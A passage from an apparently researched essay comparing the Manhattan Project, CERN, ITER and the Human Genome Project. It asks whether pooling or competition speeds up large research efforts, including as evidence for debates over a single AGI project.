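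The bomb design had a back-up too. The simplest design was a gun that fired one piece of nuclear material into another. In spring 1944 the scientists found that it would not work for plutonium, which would start reacting before the pieces had come together. A second group was already developing implosion, in which explosives squeeze a ball of plutonium from all sides, according to Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020). Without that head start, the $390 million works at Hanford would have been producing plutonium before anyone could build a bomb that used it.

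With hindsight, the uranium route was unnecessary. Ord notes that the first uranium and plutonium bombs were ready within three days of each other, although the uranium process cost about three times as much and yielded fewer bombs. Skipping the three enrichment plants would have saved $1 billion and still produced a bomb at about the same time, but nobody knew in 1942 that implosion would succeed. Nelson later used the project to illustrate the value of parallel attempts, but it went well beyond his advice to try several approaches while they are cheap, because Groves built full-scale factories before he knew which of them would work.

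### The race with Germany

In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that Germany might be dropping atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American bombs were due. According to Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Compton had no access to intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists knew what the Americans knew. The German physicists knew that a bomb was possible, but thought it would take an immense effort for which Germany could hardly spare the resources, and that nobody else was likely to succeed either. Germany stopped giving the bomb priority in 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production.

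The Allies learned this slowly. British intelligence concluded by the end of 1943 that the German programme was making no significant progress. Groves replied in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but that he could not rule one out while reports of German uranium stocks remained unexplained. In February the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, told members of Congress that the United States was probably in a race, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

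The best evidence came from Alsos, a mission of Allied scientists and intelligence officers who followed the advancing troops. In November 1944 they reached the university at Strasbourg, where several leading German scientists worked, and found a large collection of papers, according to HistoryNet. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, concluded that month that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves seems to have doubted this until the Allies seized the remaining German materials and scientists in spring 1945.

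The project did not slow down as its rival faded. Employment peaked in June 1944, about six months after the British had reached their conclusion. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist with the British delegation, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when it became clear that there was no race. Groves could always point to gaps in the intelligence, and he thought that even a very late German bomb would be intolerable. The United States was also still at war with Japan, and the bomb's purpose gradually changed from deterring Germany to attacking Japan.

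The race was real in 1941, when the two countries were in similar positions, but mostly imaginary afterwards. The mistaken belief that it continued probably still sped up the bomb, because fear of Germany was a main reason the United States committed to building it in 1942. The American overestimate of Soviet missiles in the late 1950s had a similar effect.

### Spies and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union gained more from Allied research than Germany did. Stalin had known about the British programme since September 1941, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), and by September 1943 Roosevelt knew that Soviet spies had penetrated the Manhattan Project. The most important of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, came to Los Alamos with the British delegation. Conant was right about secrecy, as Wellerstein observes, but wrong to think that the British had little to offer. Members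 of the delegation, including Fuchs, made major contributions at Los Alamos. Excluding the British would not have stopped the leaks, since Theodore Hall, an American physicist at Los Alamos, also passed secrets to Moscow.

The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American plutonium design. Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The figure is uncertain because Soviet scientists still had to check what the spies sent, and stolen drawings could not supply the plutonium. A serious shortage of uranium also slowed the programme. Igor Kurchatov, who led it, said that uranium captured in Germany brought forward the first plutonium reactor by about a year, which may have mattered as much as the spying. Even with the design and proof from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible, the Soviet Union needed four more years and, by one estimate,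 about 600,000 workers.

### Safety in a hurry

Under time pressure, the project's leaders had decided by November 1942 to skip pilot plants, a normal precaution, and go straight from research to full-scale production, according to Lenfle. Wellerstein writes that construction workers faced more danger than anyone else on the project, mostly from ordinary accidents such as being run over by a cement truck.

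In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised a far larger, theoretical danger. The heat of an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and if each fusion released enough heat to cause the next, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Hans Bethe soon calculated that the reaction would almost certainly die out, because hot gas radiates energy away faster than the fusion would replace it. Teller and two colleagues finished a fuller analysis only in August 1946, a year after the bombs fell on Japan. They reached the same conclusion but recommended further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

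The scientists took the question seriously and got the answer right. But the people who judged the risk were also building the bomb, and secrecy prevented outsiders from checking their work. The calculation took a few theorists little time, so it does not show how much delay the project's leaders would have accepted if the answer had been less clear.

The best-known laboratory accidents happened after the wartime deadlines had passed. On 21 August 1945, about a week after Japan announced its surrender, Harry Daghlian was working alone at Los Alamos, stacking metal bricks around a ball of plutonium to reflect neutrons back into it. He dropped a brick onto the pile, which set off a brief chain reaction, and he died 25 days later. In May 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a metal shell over the same ball, using a screwdriver to keep a gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later.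 Los Alamos then stopped doing such experiments by hand. Habits formed during the war may still have contributed to both deaths.

### Did pooling make it faster?

Some supporters of a single Western AGI project cite the atomic bomb as evidence that pooling research under one government speeds it up. Critics reply that almost nobody was building a bomb before the Manhattan Project, so the example only compares having a project with having none.

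The critics are mostly right about the United States. By Ord's figures, it spent $15 million in the three years before it fully committed and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Spending over a hundred times as much would speed up almost any research, whether the money went to one organisation or five.

Britain did have its own programme, however, so its case is evidence about the effects of pooling. British officials estimated that Britain alone would probably have finished too late for the war in Europe. By joining the American project, its scientists helped build a working bomb by 1945. The Americans gained less from the merger. Their project grew very quickly during the months in 1943 when the two countries were barely sharing information, although by March Conant and his colleagues had decided they wanted British help with bomb design and gaseous diffusion. Britain probably did most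 to speed up the American project in 1941, through the MAUD report, the advice on fast neutrons and Oliphant's visit. The two programmes were still separate then, so this help did not require a common organisation.

The case also does not show how quickly several governments could work if they shared control. Groves had one main funder, a joint committee that seldom met, and no need to divide contracts among member states. Ord also warns that newer technologies may develop without a world war and through companies instead of national programmes. AI companies already spend heavily on frontier models, so a single AGI project would have to outpace several well-funded developers, whereas the Manhattan Project replaced only small research programmes.

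## CERN and ITER: large machines built by many states

Many governments share control of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. The Manhattan Project also drew on scientists from several countries, but one government ran it. CERN has had one of the world's leading accelerators for most of the years since 1959, and its scientists found the Higgs boson in 2012. ITER's planners once expected to switch it on in 2016 and now expect to do so in 2034. People who doubt that pooling research between countries works often point to fusion. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorts plans to copy CERN for AI into five concepts.

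### How CERN works

After the Second World War, European physicists could not match the accelerators that the United States was building, and many of the best were leaving for America. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reprints several founding documents, including a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a conference in Lausanne in 1949 and a UNESCO resolution of 1950. Diplomats then drafted a treaty in the 18 months they had allotted, according to CERN's *The convention is complete*. The treaty came into force in September 1954, almost five years after de Broglie's message, which is longer than the Manhattan Project took to build a bomb.

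CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) normally requires each member state to contribute in proportion to its net national income, but gives each state one vote regardless of how much it pays. Two-thirds of the states voting can pass a budget, so no single government can block it. States that fall too far behind on their payments lose their vote. A director-general runs the laboratory, and the staff may not take instructions from any government. The laboratory must publish its results and may not do military work.

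CERN has its own budget and places its own contracts. It gives some preference to firms from countries that have received few orders, but its engineers decide what to buy and can require the supplier to deliver it.

### Keeping up with the Americans

CERN's first large accelerator, the Proton Synchrotron, started in November 1959 and was briefly the most powerful in the world. Brookhaven, an American national laboratory, started a slightly stronger one the next summer. Physicists at Brookhaven then made most of the famous discoveries of that generation, including a second kind of neutrino in 1962. CERN had less experience and fewer good detectors, and its first major discovery came only in 1973.

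CERN did much better in the search for the W and Z bosons, the particles that carry the weak nuclear force. In 1976 the Italian physicist Carlo Rubbia and two colleagues suggested sending protons and antiprotons in opposite directions around an existing ring instead of waiting for a new accelerator. Fermilab, the American national laboratory near Chicago, turned the idea down and concentrated on its next machine, the Tevatron. CERN approved it in 1978, although nobody had yet collected enough antiprotons. The collider was running by 1981, and CERN's physicists found the W in January 1983 and the Z a few months later. The Tevatron did not produce its first collisions until October 1985. Shared control evidently did not stop CERN from taking a risk quickly.

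The United States answered with the Superconducting Super Collider, an 87-kilometre ring in Texas that would have collided protons at 40 teraelectronvolts (TeV), compared with 14 TeV for CERN's planned Large Hadron Collider (LHC). But the estimated cost of the American machine rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion, and the government found few foreign partners to share the cost. Congress cancelled the project in October 1993, after spending about $2 billion. CERN's members approved the LHC the following year, to be built in a 27-kilometre tunnel already dug for an earlier collider.

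The LHC also had delays and failures. CERN at one point planned to start it in 2005, but a cost overrun that managers disclosed in 2001 pushed the date to 2007. In March 2007 the supports of a magnet that Fermilab had supplied broke in a pressure test. Beams first circulated in September 2008. Nine days later an electrical connection between two magnets failed, and the escaping helium damaged dozens of magnets. Repairs took 14 months, and CERN then ran the machine at little more than half its intended energy until 2013.

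This delay gave the Tevatron a chance to find the Higgs boson first. The Higgs is the particle associated with the field that gives other elementary particles their mass, and the Tevatron's physicists, who had found the top quark in 1995, were already searching for it. They asked to run the machine for three more years, but the Department of Energy declined to fund the extension, and Fermilab shut the Tevatron down in September 2011. On 2 July 2012 its physicists reported an excess of events that chance alone would produce about once in 550 tries. CERN announced the discovery of the Higgs two days later.

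CERN won the race to find the Higgs partly because its rivals' funder gave up twice. American physicists would probably have found it first if Congress had paid for the Super Collider and the machine had started around 1999, as planned. CERN's treaty also helped, because no single parliament can close the laboratory through its annual budget vote. Members can still cut their contributions, as they did in the late 1990s, and CERN later borrowed money to finish the LHC.

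### Rivals inside the laboratory

Teams at CERN share an accelerator but analyze their data separately. In the search for the W and Z bosons, two teams, UA1 and UA2, built different detectors at different points on the ring. They presented their evidence for the W on successive days in January 1983, with six candidate events from UA1 and four from UA2. Ten events from a single detector would have been weak evidence, because the detector might have had a hidden fault. Finding them in two detectors of different design made that explanation less likely.

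The LHC has two large general-purpose detectors, ATLAS and CMS. Each has a collaboration of about 3,000 scientists, its own magnets and its own software. The teams took data from the same beams but analysed them separately and kept their results from each other until they were nearly ready to announce them. In 2012 the CMS physicists also hid the most interesting part of their new data from themselves until they had settled their methods, so that they could not adjust the methods to produce a signal.

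| 2012 results | ATLAS | CMS |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of evidence announced on 4 July | 5.0 sigma | 4.9 sigma |
| Strength of evidence in the published paper | 5.9 sigma | 5.0 sigma |
| Mass in the published paper | 126.0 ± 0.6 GeV | 125.3 ± 0.6 GeV |

Sigma measures how far a result lies from what chance would produce. Physicists usually claim a discovery at 5 sigma, which means a chance of about 1 in 3.5 million that background events alone would produce a signal that strong. The two masses differ by 0.7 gigaelectronvolts, which is within the combined uncertainty of about 0.85 (√(0.6² + 0.6²)), so the teams' results agreed.

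Separate teams can still make the same mistake. In December 2015 both ATLAS and CMS reported a surplus of photon pairs at around 750 GeV. Theorists wrote hundreds of papers about a possible new particle, but the surplus vanished when the machine produced more data the next year. A second detector protects better against errors in equipment and analysis than against chance when thousands of people are looking in many places for anything unusual.

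Building two detectors for one collider fits Nelson's advice to pursue several approaches where each is cheap compared with the whole system. The second detector cost around half a billion Swiss francs in materials, while a second LHC would have cost billions. The detector teams also competed for credit, as rival laboratories would.

### How ITER's members divide the work

Fusion releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei. ITER is a *tokamak*, a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold a gas so hot that its nuclei fuse. It should produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, for 400 seconds at a time, but it will not generate electricity. The idea of a joint project between the Cold War powers dates from 1985, and McCray (2010) traces ITER's other roots to European planning in the 1970s.

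Seven members signed the ITER agreement in 2006: the European Union, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. According to ITER, Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the others 9.1%. The members contribute about nine-tenths of the total in kind, as finished parts and buildings. Each member has its own agency, with a separate staff and budget, which hires companies to make the parts. The central ITER Organization specifies and assembles the parts but does not pay the manufacturers. Members earn credit for each part at a value fixed in advance, regardless of what it costs them.

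ITER's members wanted their industries to learn how to build fusion reactors, so they split the most instructive jobs. ITER reports that six of the seven members make magnets, five make the panels that line the chamber, and India and the United States share the cooling water system. Antena 3's *Cum a ajuns Rusia să colaboreze la cel mai mare reactor termonuclear* cites The Economist as quoting Michel Claessens, who says that every country insisted on making critical components and that the resulting division of work was worse than it could have been.

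The steel vacuum vessel at the centre of ITER must be highly symmetrical, and the American Security Project argues that one manufacturer should have built it. Instead, the members agreed that Europe would make seven of its nine sectors and South Korea two. In 2016 they moved two more sectors to South Korea, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026).

This arrangement causes delay because assembly has to wait for the slowest supplier. If six members each have an independent 80% chance of delivering their magnets on time, the chance that all six do so is 0.8⁶, or 26%. Adding teams makes a delay at ITER more likely because every team has to succeed. Extra teams help when they try different routes to the same result and only one has to succeed, as in the Manhattan Project's search for a way to enrich uranium.

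ITER's engineers were still changing the design after manufacturing had begun, and a change to one part could affect a neighbouring part that another country was making. Until 2015 the central organisation had no reserve fund to pay for late changes. The European Commission's *Mid-term progress report in accordance with Article 5b of the Council Decision* (2019) identifies the immature design as a main cause of delay and extra cost, and records that some parts were expected up to 45 months behind the 2010 schedule.

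Politics also affected appointments. Japan received the right to name the first director-general as consolation for losing the contest to host the reactor, and the partners let it name the second too, according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* (2014). The second, Osamu Motojima, said nationality sometimes kept him from choosing the best-qualified people for senior posts. The chairman of ITER's council replied that Motojima had the power to choose them but did not always resist political pressure. An outside review in 2013 warned that the project "could drift out of control" and found that staff at the centre did not think their success depended on the national agencies. An Indian team had raised many of the same problems two years earlier.

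Delays then made funding harder to get. In 2014 an American official defended a lower budget request by saying that ITER had no reliable schedule, while the head of the US project office warned that the lower budget would cause further delays.

### ITER's moving dates

Accounts of ITER's early schedule differ by a year or two. Scientific American reports that the planned start moved from 2016 to 2018 and then to late 2020, whereas Physics Today gives 2019 as the start date set in 2008. The costs below are for different things, because no member's accounts cover the whole project. The early American figures come from AIP's *Report Reviews Challenges to US ITER Program*.

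| When planners set the date | First operation | Experiments with full fusion fuel | Cost estimate from around that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2000s | 2016 | – | US share: $1.1 billion |
| 2008 | 2018 or 2019 | – | – |
| Early 2010s | Late 2020 | 2026 at the earliest | – |
| 2014 (informal) | About 2023 | – | US share: $3.9 to $6.5 billion |
| 2016 | 2025 | 2035 | EU share still to pay after 2020: €10.4 billion |
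| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | Central organisation: €5 billion more |

The 2024 plan is the latest official schedule. According to ITER's *Press conference*, the members are still reviewing the extra €5 billion. Antena 3, citing the US Congressional Research Service, reports that the total cost has risen from $18 billion to $32.4 billion, in 2023 dollars.

The nine-year slip in ITER's first operation between the 2016 and 2024 plans exaggerates the delay, because the plans define first operation differently. In the 2016 plan it was a brief low-power test before workers had installed several key parts, while in the 2024 plan it is the start of 27 months of research with a much more complete machine. A fairer comparison is the date when ITER starts using full fusion fuel, a mixture of deuterium and tritium, which slipped by four years.

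ITER's *Press Conference Summary* (2024) attributes the delay to the pandemic, unexpectedly difficult parts, poor quality and optimistic planning. The pandemic cannot explain all of it. According to Scientific American, a magnet coil and a vessel section that managers had expected in 2017 were not ready until January and April 2020, so most of that delay came before the factories closed. The 2016 schedule also allowed no time for setbacks, although the European Commission thought that up to two years would be sensible. In March 2019 the Commission judged that ITER was on schedule, but by October 2020 ITER was telling its members that it could not meet the 2025 date.

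Some parts arrived with faults. Tests in late 2021 found cracks in the cooling pipes of a heat shield, and ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted a section of the reactor back out of its pit, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Workers also spent three years correcting the edges of vessel sectors so they could weld the sectors together, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла*.

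Progress has since improved. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of the nine sections of the reactor's core almost six months ahead of schedule. Europe's last vessel sector reached the site by October, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). ITER attributes the faster pace to what its teams learned from each lift. The members still supply parts in kind, so better management and practice evidently helped without a new treaty. But assembly is also the stage that the central organisation controls most.

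### Private companies and the argument over centralised funding

Private fusion companies have raised billions of dollars, and some promise results before ITER starts, but their achievements so far are more modest. In 2021 Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a large magnet at 20 tesla, far stronger than ITER's, and later published the results. The company's demonstration reactor, SPARC, was still under construction in February 2026, according to POWER's *Research Brings Results in Search for ‘Holy Grail’ of Clean Energy*. That month another American company, Helion, reported fusion with deuterium and tritium and a temperature of 150 million degrees Celsius, a first for a private company according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Fusion nucléaire : les startups privées sont-elles en train de doubler ITER ?*. These figures are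 Helion's own, and reaching that temperature does not mean the machine produces more energy than it consumes.

Publicly funded machines have produced more. The Joint European Torus (JET), a tokamak in England shared by European countries, released 69 megajoules of fusion energy in one experiment in 2023. In 2022, an American government laboratory got more energy out of a fuel pellet than its lasers had put in.

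Some critics blame centralisation for fusion's slow progress. They say that in the 1960s many groups tried different designs and learned quickly, but supporters of ever larger tokamaks then won most of the public money, and designs that might have worked at a smaller scale were never properly tested. Others argue that progress was slow because fusion was hard. In their view, scientists needed bigger machines because the magnets and materials of the time were too weak, and governments pooled their money because the machines had become too expensive for one country.

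The tokamak earned its early lead. In 1968 Soviet scientists reported far higher temperatures than other groups had reached, and a British team took its own instruments to Moscow and confirmed them. Laboratories around the world then chose to switch to tokamaks. Dasgupta and Maskin's model predicts this kind of crowding among competitors, even without a central planner. But the critics are right that funding decisions later closed off alternatives. In 1986 the United States finished a large fusion machine of a different type, which cost more than $300 million, and shut it down before running an experiment.

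If the plasma's pressure stays in the same proportion to the magnetic pressure, the fusion power from each cubic metre rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field, so doubling the field gives 16 times the power. ITER has a field of 5.3 tesla in the plasma and a radius of 6.2 metres, according to the ICTP-IAEA Fusion Energy School (2026). SPARC's published design has 12.2 tesla and 1.85 metres. By this rule, SPARC's stronger field would give about 28 times as much power per cubic metre, which is why a much smaller machine might do a similar job. SPARC's magnets use superconducting tape that manufacturers could not supply in large quantities when ITER's designers settled on their magnets in about 2001.

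Better magnets probably explain most of the recent interest in small tokamaks, but this does not show whether some neglected design would have worked sooner. Private companies are now testing several such designs, but they draw on decades of published research from public machines, so their speed does not reliably show what competition alone would have achieved.

### Why the two records differ

JET, a joint European fusion project, kept up with national ones, which suggests that the difficulty of fusion relative to particle physics does not fully explain the difference between CERN and ITER. European countries set JET up in 1978 with one site and a central budget, much like CERN. It started in June 1983, six months after its American rival at Princeton and almost two years before Japan's. In 1997 it produced 16 megawatts of fusion power, compared with a best of about 11 at Princeton.

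However, JET was a smaller step than ITER. The ITER Organization says its tokamak is nearly ten times as large as any earlier one, and many of its parts are the first of their kind. CERN has usually built on existing facilities. The Proton Synchrotron of 1959 still feeds protons towards the LHC, which was built in an existing tunnel. Even with a central budget, ITER might have been several years late.

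Having members contribute parts instead of money does not always cause long delays. Universities and institutes in dozens of countries supplied pieces of ATLAS and CMS, and both detectors were ready when the LHC was. Many of the suppliers were physicists who wanted to use the detector, which gave them a reason to deliver pieces that fitted. ITER's parts, by contrast, come from contractors who answer to a national agency.

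Europe and Japan built JT-60SA, a tokamak in Japan, together, largely by contributing parts rather than money. They aimed to finish it by the end of 2020. It first produced plasma in late 2023, then closed for upgrades, and new experiments should begin at the end of 2026, according to OKDIARIO's *The world’s largest operating tokamak, JT-60SA, has begun integrated commissioning*. The delay was shorter than ITER's, as one would expect with two partners instead of seven, but JT-60SA is also smaller and simpler.

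CERN also had strong rivals for most of its history, whereas ITER had no competitor of its size. Fear of losing to Fermilab may have made CERN's members more willing to approve Rubbia's risky proposal. But Congress cancelled the Super Collider even though its supporters warned that Europe would take the lead.

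## The human genome: a public consortium against a private company

The Human Genome Project, a public effort, began in 1990 and planned to read the order of the roughly three billion chemical units, or bases, in human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the American biologist Craig Venter launched a private company, Celera Genomics, to do the same within three years. Both sides announced drafts in June 2000, and the public project finished in 2003. New machines and earlier planning helped speed up the work, though many people credit the competition.

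### The public project

The American agencies that started the project budgeted about $200 million a year for 15 years, according to *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018). The project became a consortium of laboratories in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and eventually China. The US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for 90% of the human sequencing.

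In the early years the laboratories sequenced very little human DNA. They mapped landmarks along the chromosomes and practised on smaller genomes, such as those of yeast and a nematode worm. They could have sequenced the human genome with 1990 technology, but only at an unacceptable cost, according to the US Department of Energy's *Human Genome Research*. The project therefore began by trying to make mapping and sequencing 10 to 20 times as efficient. It had sequenced about 1% of the human genome by early 1996 and 6% by October 1998. The project looked far behind when Celera appeared, although its planners had meant to do most of the sequencing late.

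In February 1996 about 50 scientists and officials met in Bermuda to coordinate the work. John Sulston and Robert Waterston, who led the worm project, proposed that laboratories release human sequence every day, as they already did with the worm. Under the *Bermuda Principles*, laboratories were to post any assembled stretch longer than 1,000 bases online, preferably daily, and send finished sequence to public databases at once. The previous American rule had given laboratories six months.

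Daily release let laboratories check one another's work and avoid sequencing the same region twice. It also made patents harder to get, because a published sequence is hard to claim as new. In 1997 the consortium limited how much of the genome a laboratory could reserve to about three times what it had released the year before, so that it could not keep others away from a region it was unlikely to finish.

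Some scientists objected to releasing data daily. Maynard Olson, a leading gene mapper, boycotted the Bermuda meeting and later said that laboratories needed more than 24 hours to check whether their machines were working properly. Venter also opposed requiring it of every laboratory. Only a few laboratories managed it, and in 1997 some released data as rarely as every three months. Even that was fast for biomedical research, which was secretive. The funders could exclude laboratories that refused to share, which gave the rule some force.

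### Two ways to assemble a genome

The sequencing machines of the 1990s could read only about 550 bases at a time. Both sides therefore broke DNA into small overlapping fragments, read them, and used computers to join those whose ends matched. The main difficulty was that much of the human genome consists of sequences that recur elsewhere in nearly the same form, so a computer could easily join a fragment to the wrong copy.

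The consortium worked clone by clone. Its scientists cut the genome into chunks of about 170,000 bases, copied each chunk in bacteria and worked out where it belonged on the chromosomes. They then broke up and reassembled each chunk separately, so a sequence that also appeared elsewhere in the genome caused no confusion.

Celera used the *whole-genome shotgun* method, which is like shredding all the volumes together. To deal with repeats, it read both ends of longer fragments, of about 2,000, 10,000 or 50,000 bases. The fragment's length gave the approximate distance between its two ends, so the computer could bridge a repeat that lay between them.

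If sequencing reads fall at random and cover the genome *c* times on average, they miss a fraction e^(−*c*) of it. Tenfold coverage misses about 0.005%, which fits Venter's forecast that his method would capture 99.99% of the main, gene-bearing part of the genome. Celera stopped at 5.1-fold coverage, which misses about 0.6%, and added the consortium's published data to its own.

Skipping the map saved only a small share of the cost. Waterston, Lander and Sulston, in *On the sequencing of the human genome*, put the cost of mapping and preparing the chunks at less than 10% of the total cost of sequencing. Celera still needed a map to place its assembled pieces on the chromosomes, and it used the consortium's.

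### The race

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1990 | The public project starts and aims to finish in 2005 |
| May 1998 | Celera announces that it will finish within three years |
| Autumn 1998 | The public project aims for a working draft by the end of 2001 and a finished sequence by the end of 2003 |
| Early 1999 | The consortium moves the draft forward to spring 2000 |
| 26 June 2000 | Both sides announce drafts at the White House |
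| February 2001 | Both publish their drafts, and Celera's sequencing effort ends |
| April 2003 | The consortium declares its sequence finished |

The project produced a finished sequence about two years ahead of its original schedule. The draft of June 2000 came five years ahead of that schedule, but it was held to a lower standard. The consortium had planned for the draft to cover at least 90% of the genome, with up to one error per 100 bases. The finished sequence had to have no more than one error per 10,000 bases and as few gaps as possible.

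Celera clearly affected the consortium's draft. After Celera's announcement, the consortium asked for more money and prioritized a rough draft, according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*. The Wellcome Trust roughly doubled its funding within days. The consortium then moved its draft deadline forward by more than a year and a half. The Scientist's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* mentions pressure from private competitors but also links the new date to a successful three-year pilot phase, which had shown that larger operations were more efficient.

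The case that Celera sped up the finished sequence is weaker. According to NHGRI (1998), the institute that led the American effort, hundreds of scientists worked for a year and a half on the plan to finish in 2003. They must have started about a year before Celera's announcement, although Celera may have influenced the final date. By the mid-1990s, Sulston and Waterston believed that the consortium could finish before 2005 with only gradual improvements to existing methods.

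Both sides benefited from a new automated sequencer that needed much less work from technicians. Celera's parent company began selling it in 1998 and had set up Celera partly to show what the machine could do. Laboratories in the consortium bought it too. They would probably have done so eventually without a race, but the race gave them a reason to buy it quickly.

The extra money is also hard to separate from the rivalry. There is some evidence that competitors made funders more willing to pay for faster sequencing, though a funder could have paid for it without one. In the early 1990s an American businessman, Frederick Bourke, offered to pay Sulston and Waterston to sequence the human genome privately. The Wellcome Trust, which had just refused to fund Sulston's worm research, then agreed to fund his human sequencing, largely because Sulston and James Watson wanted to keep the genome in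 the public domain. Fear of a German bomb similarly helped increase the Manhattan Project's budget.

Rivalry probably brought the draft forward by a year or more. It may have had less effect on the date of the finished sequence, since the consortium was already preparing to speed up.

### Celera's use of public data

Celera reportedly spent about $300 million, a tenth of the public project's planned budget. This comparison greatly overstates Celera's efficiency, because the public budget also paid for maps, better technology and the genomes of five other organisms. Celera benefited from much of that work.

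Scientists still disagreed about how much the public data had contributed to Celera's sequence. Celera had cut the consortium's sequence into 550-base pieces and assembled them with its own 27 million reads. Waterston and colleagues, all leaders of the public project, argued that the result was therefore not independent. Each piece overlapped the next by half, so the pieces covered the consortium's sequence twice. Random reads with that coverage miss about 14% of a genome, but these evenly spaced pieces left no gaps within the stretches that the consortium had already assembled.

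Waterston and colleagues tested how much information the pieces preserved by cutting up the finished sequence of chromosome 22 in the same way and reassembling it. Half of the reassembled sequence lay in unbroken stretches of at least 421,000 bases, compared with 11,000 for random reads that covered the chromosome five times.

Myers, Sutton and colleagues replied for Celera in *On the sequencing and assembly of the human genome* that this test was too easy. Chromosome 22 is only about 1% of the genome, and its sequence was finished, whereas most of the public data was short, unordered stretches with errors. When they repeated the test on all the public data and allowed for errors, the figure fell to 6,800 bases. They argued that Celera's paired reads had put the sequence in order over long distances. Half of Celera's published sequence lay in ordered groups of more than 3.5 million bases,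 compared with less than 0.3 million for the consortium's.

The two tests measure different things. The public data gave Celera many short stretches of assembled sequence, and the public maps showed where they belonged. Neither supplied the long-range order, which came from Celera's own reads.

*Whole-genome shotgun assembly and comparison of human genome assemblies* (Istrail et al., 2004) later presented a version of the human genome that Celera had assembled in 2001 almost entirely from its own data. Venter hoped it would settle the matter, but a critic from the public project was unimpressed, according to *Celera defends human sequence* (Holding, 2004). Celera could probably have produced a useful but less complete draft without the consortium's sequence.

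Waterston and colleagues conclude that openness is the way to go fast. Their argument is stronger for the field as a whole than for the consortium, which published its data daily and so helped a competitor that restricted the use of its own data.

### What happened to Celera's genes

Finishing sooner lets later research start sooner, but the terms for using the result affect how much research follows. Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, measured the effect of these terms by studying genes that Celera had sequenced before the consortium.

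Celera let anyone view its data, and academics could use them freely for non-commercial research. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. These terms applied to each gene only until the consortium also sequenced it, which happened by 2003 at the latest. Customers knew this but paid because they did not want to wait.

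Williams compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the consortium had sequenced in 2001 and made public immediately.

| Outcome by 2009 | Celera genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average scientific publications since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Share with at least tentative evidence of a link to a trait or disease | 40% | 56% |
| Share with strong evidence of such a link | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Share used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

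This comparison exaggerates the effect, because the consortium had deliberately sequenced some medically important genes early, which left Celera with less promising ones. After adjusting for the number of papers on each gene before 2001, Williams found that the size of the shortfall depended on the outcome measured. She estimates the overall reduction in later research and product development at about 20 to 30%.

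She also compared Celera genes with one another. The consortium sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications about a gene did not predict which year it was sequenced. Annual publications on the later group soon caught up, but knowledge of those genes' links to traits and diseases lagged for years. The results are consistent with each extra year under Celera's terms permanently delaying knowledge of a gene by a year.

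Celera's brief restrictions did lasting harm partly because licensing was difficult, even though Celera wanted to sell licences and companies wanted to buy them. Companies usually negotiated a licence after they had already invested in a product, when Celera could demand more. Companies also had to reveal their idea to Celera, which might develop a competing product. Some academics were unsure what the terms allowed, and one did not know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students.

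Scientists who avoided Celera's genes may have worked on other genes instead, which would make the total loss smaller. Williams also does not claim that the world would have been better off without Celera, because its entry may have sped up the sequencing of the whole genome.

Celera's genes made up about 6% of the total, so losing 20 to 30% of the research on them is roughly a 1.2 to 1.8% loss across the genome, assuming all genes attract equal research. Over the nine years from 2001 to 2009, that equals about one to two months of research. If Celera brought the whole sequence forward by more than two months, the earlier start may have outweighed the loss.

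The loss was this small because the public project kept going. If governments had left the job to Celera in 1998, the company could have restricted far more genes for much longer. Competition worked well here partly because one competitor gave its results away. Williams suggests that a government might have done even better by paying Celera a lump sum to release its data immediately, which would have rewarded the company without restricting later research.

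### The missing 8%

Neither side sequenced the whole genome. The consortium's finished sequence of 2003 left out about 8%, mostly long repetitive regions. Celera's draft also lacked the dense repeats near the centromeres (the narrow points of the chromosomes), as Myers and colleagues acknowledged.

The Telomere-to-Telomere consortium, named after the tips of the chromosomes, filled these gaps. It was an open collaboration of about 100 scientists, led by Karen Miga of the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Adam Phillippy of NHGRI. Its members released data before publication, as the Human Genome Project had done. In 2022 they published the first human genome sequence that was complete except for the Y chromosome, adding or correcting nearly 200 million bases. They published the complete Y chromosome in 2023.

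New machines made this possible. Some could read about 20,000 bases at a time with high accuracy, and others could read more than 100,000 with more errors, so a single read could span many of the repeats that earlier methods could not resolve. The scientists also used cells with two almost identical sets of chromosomes, which meant they did not have to separate the versions a person inherits from each parent.

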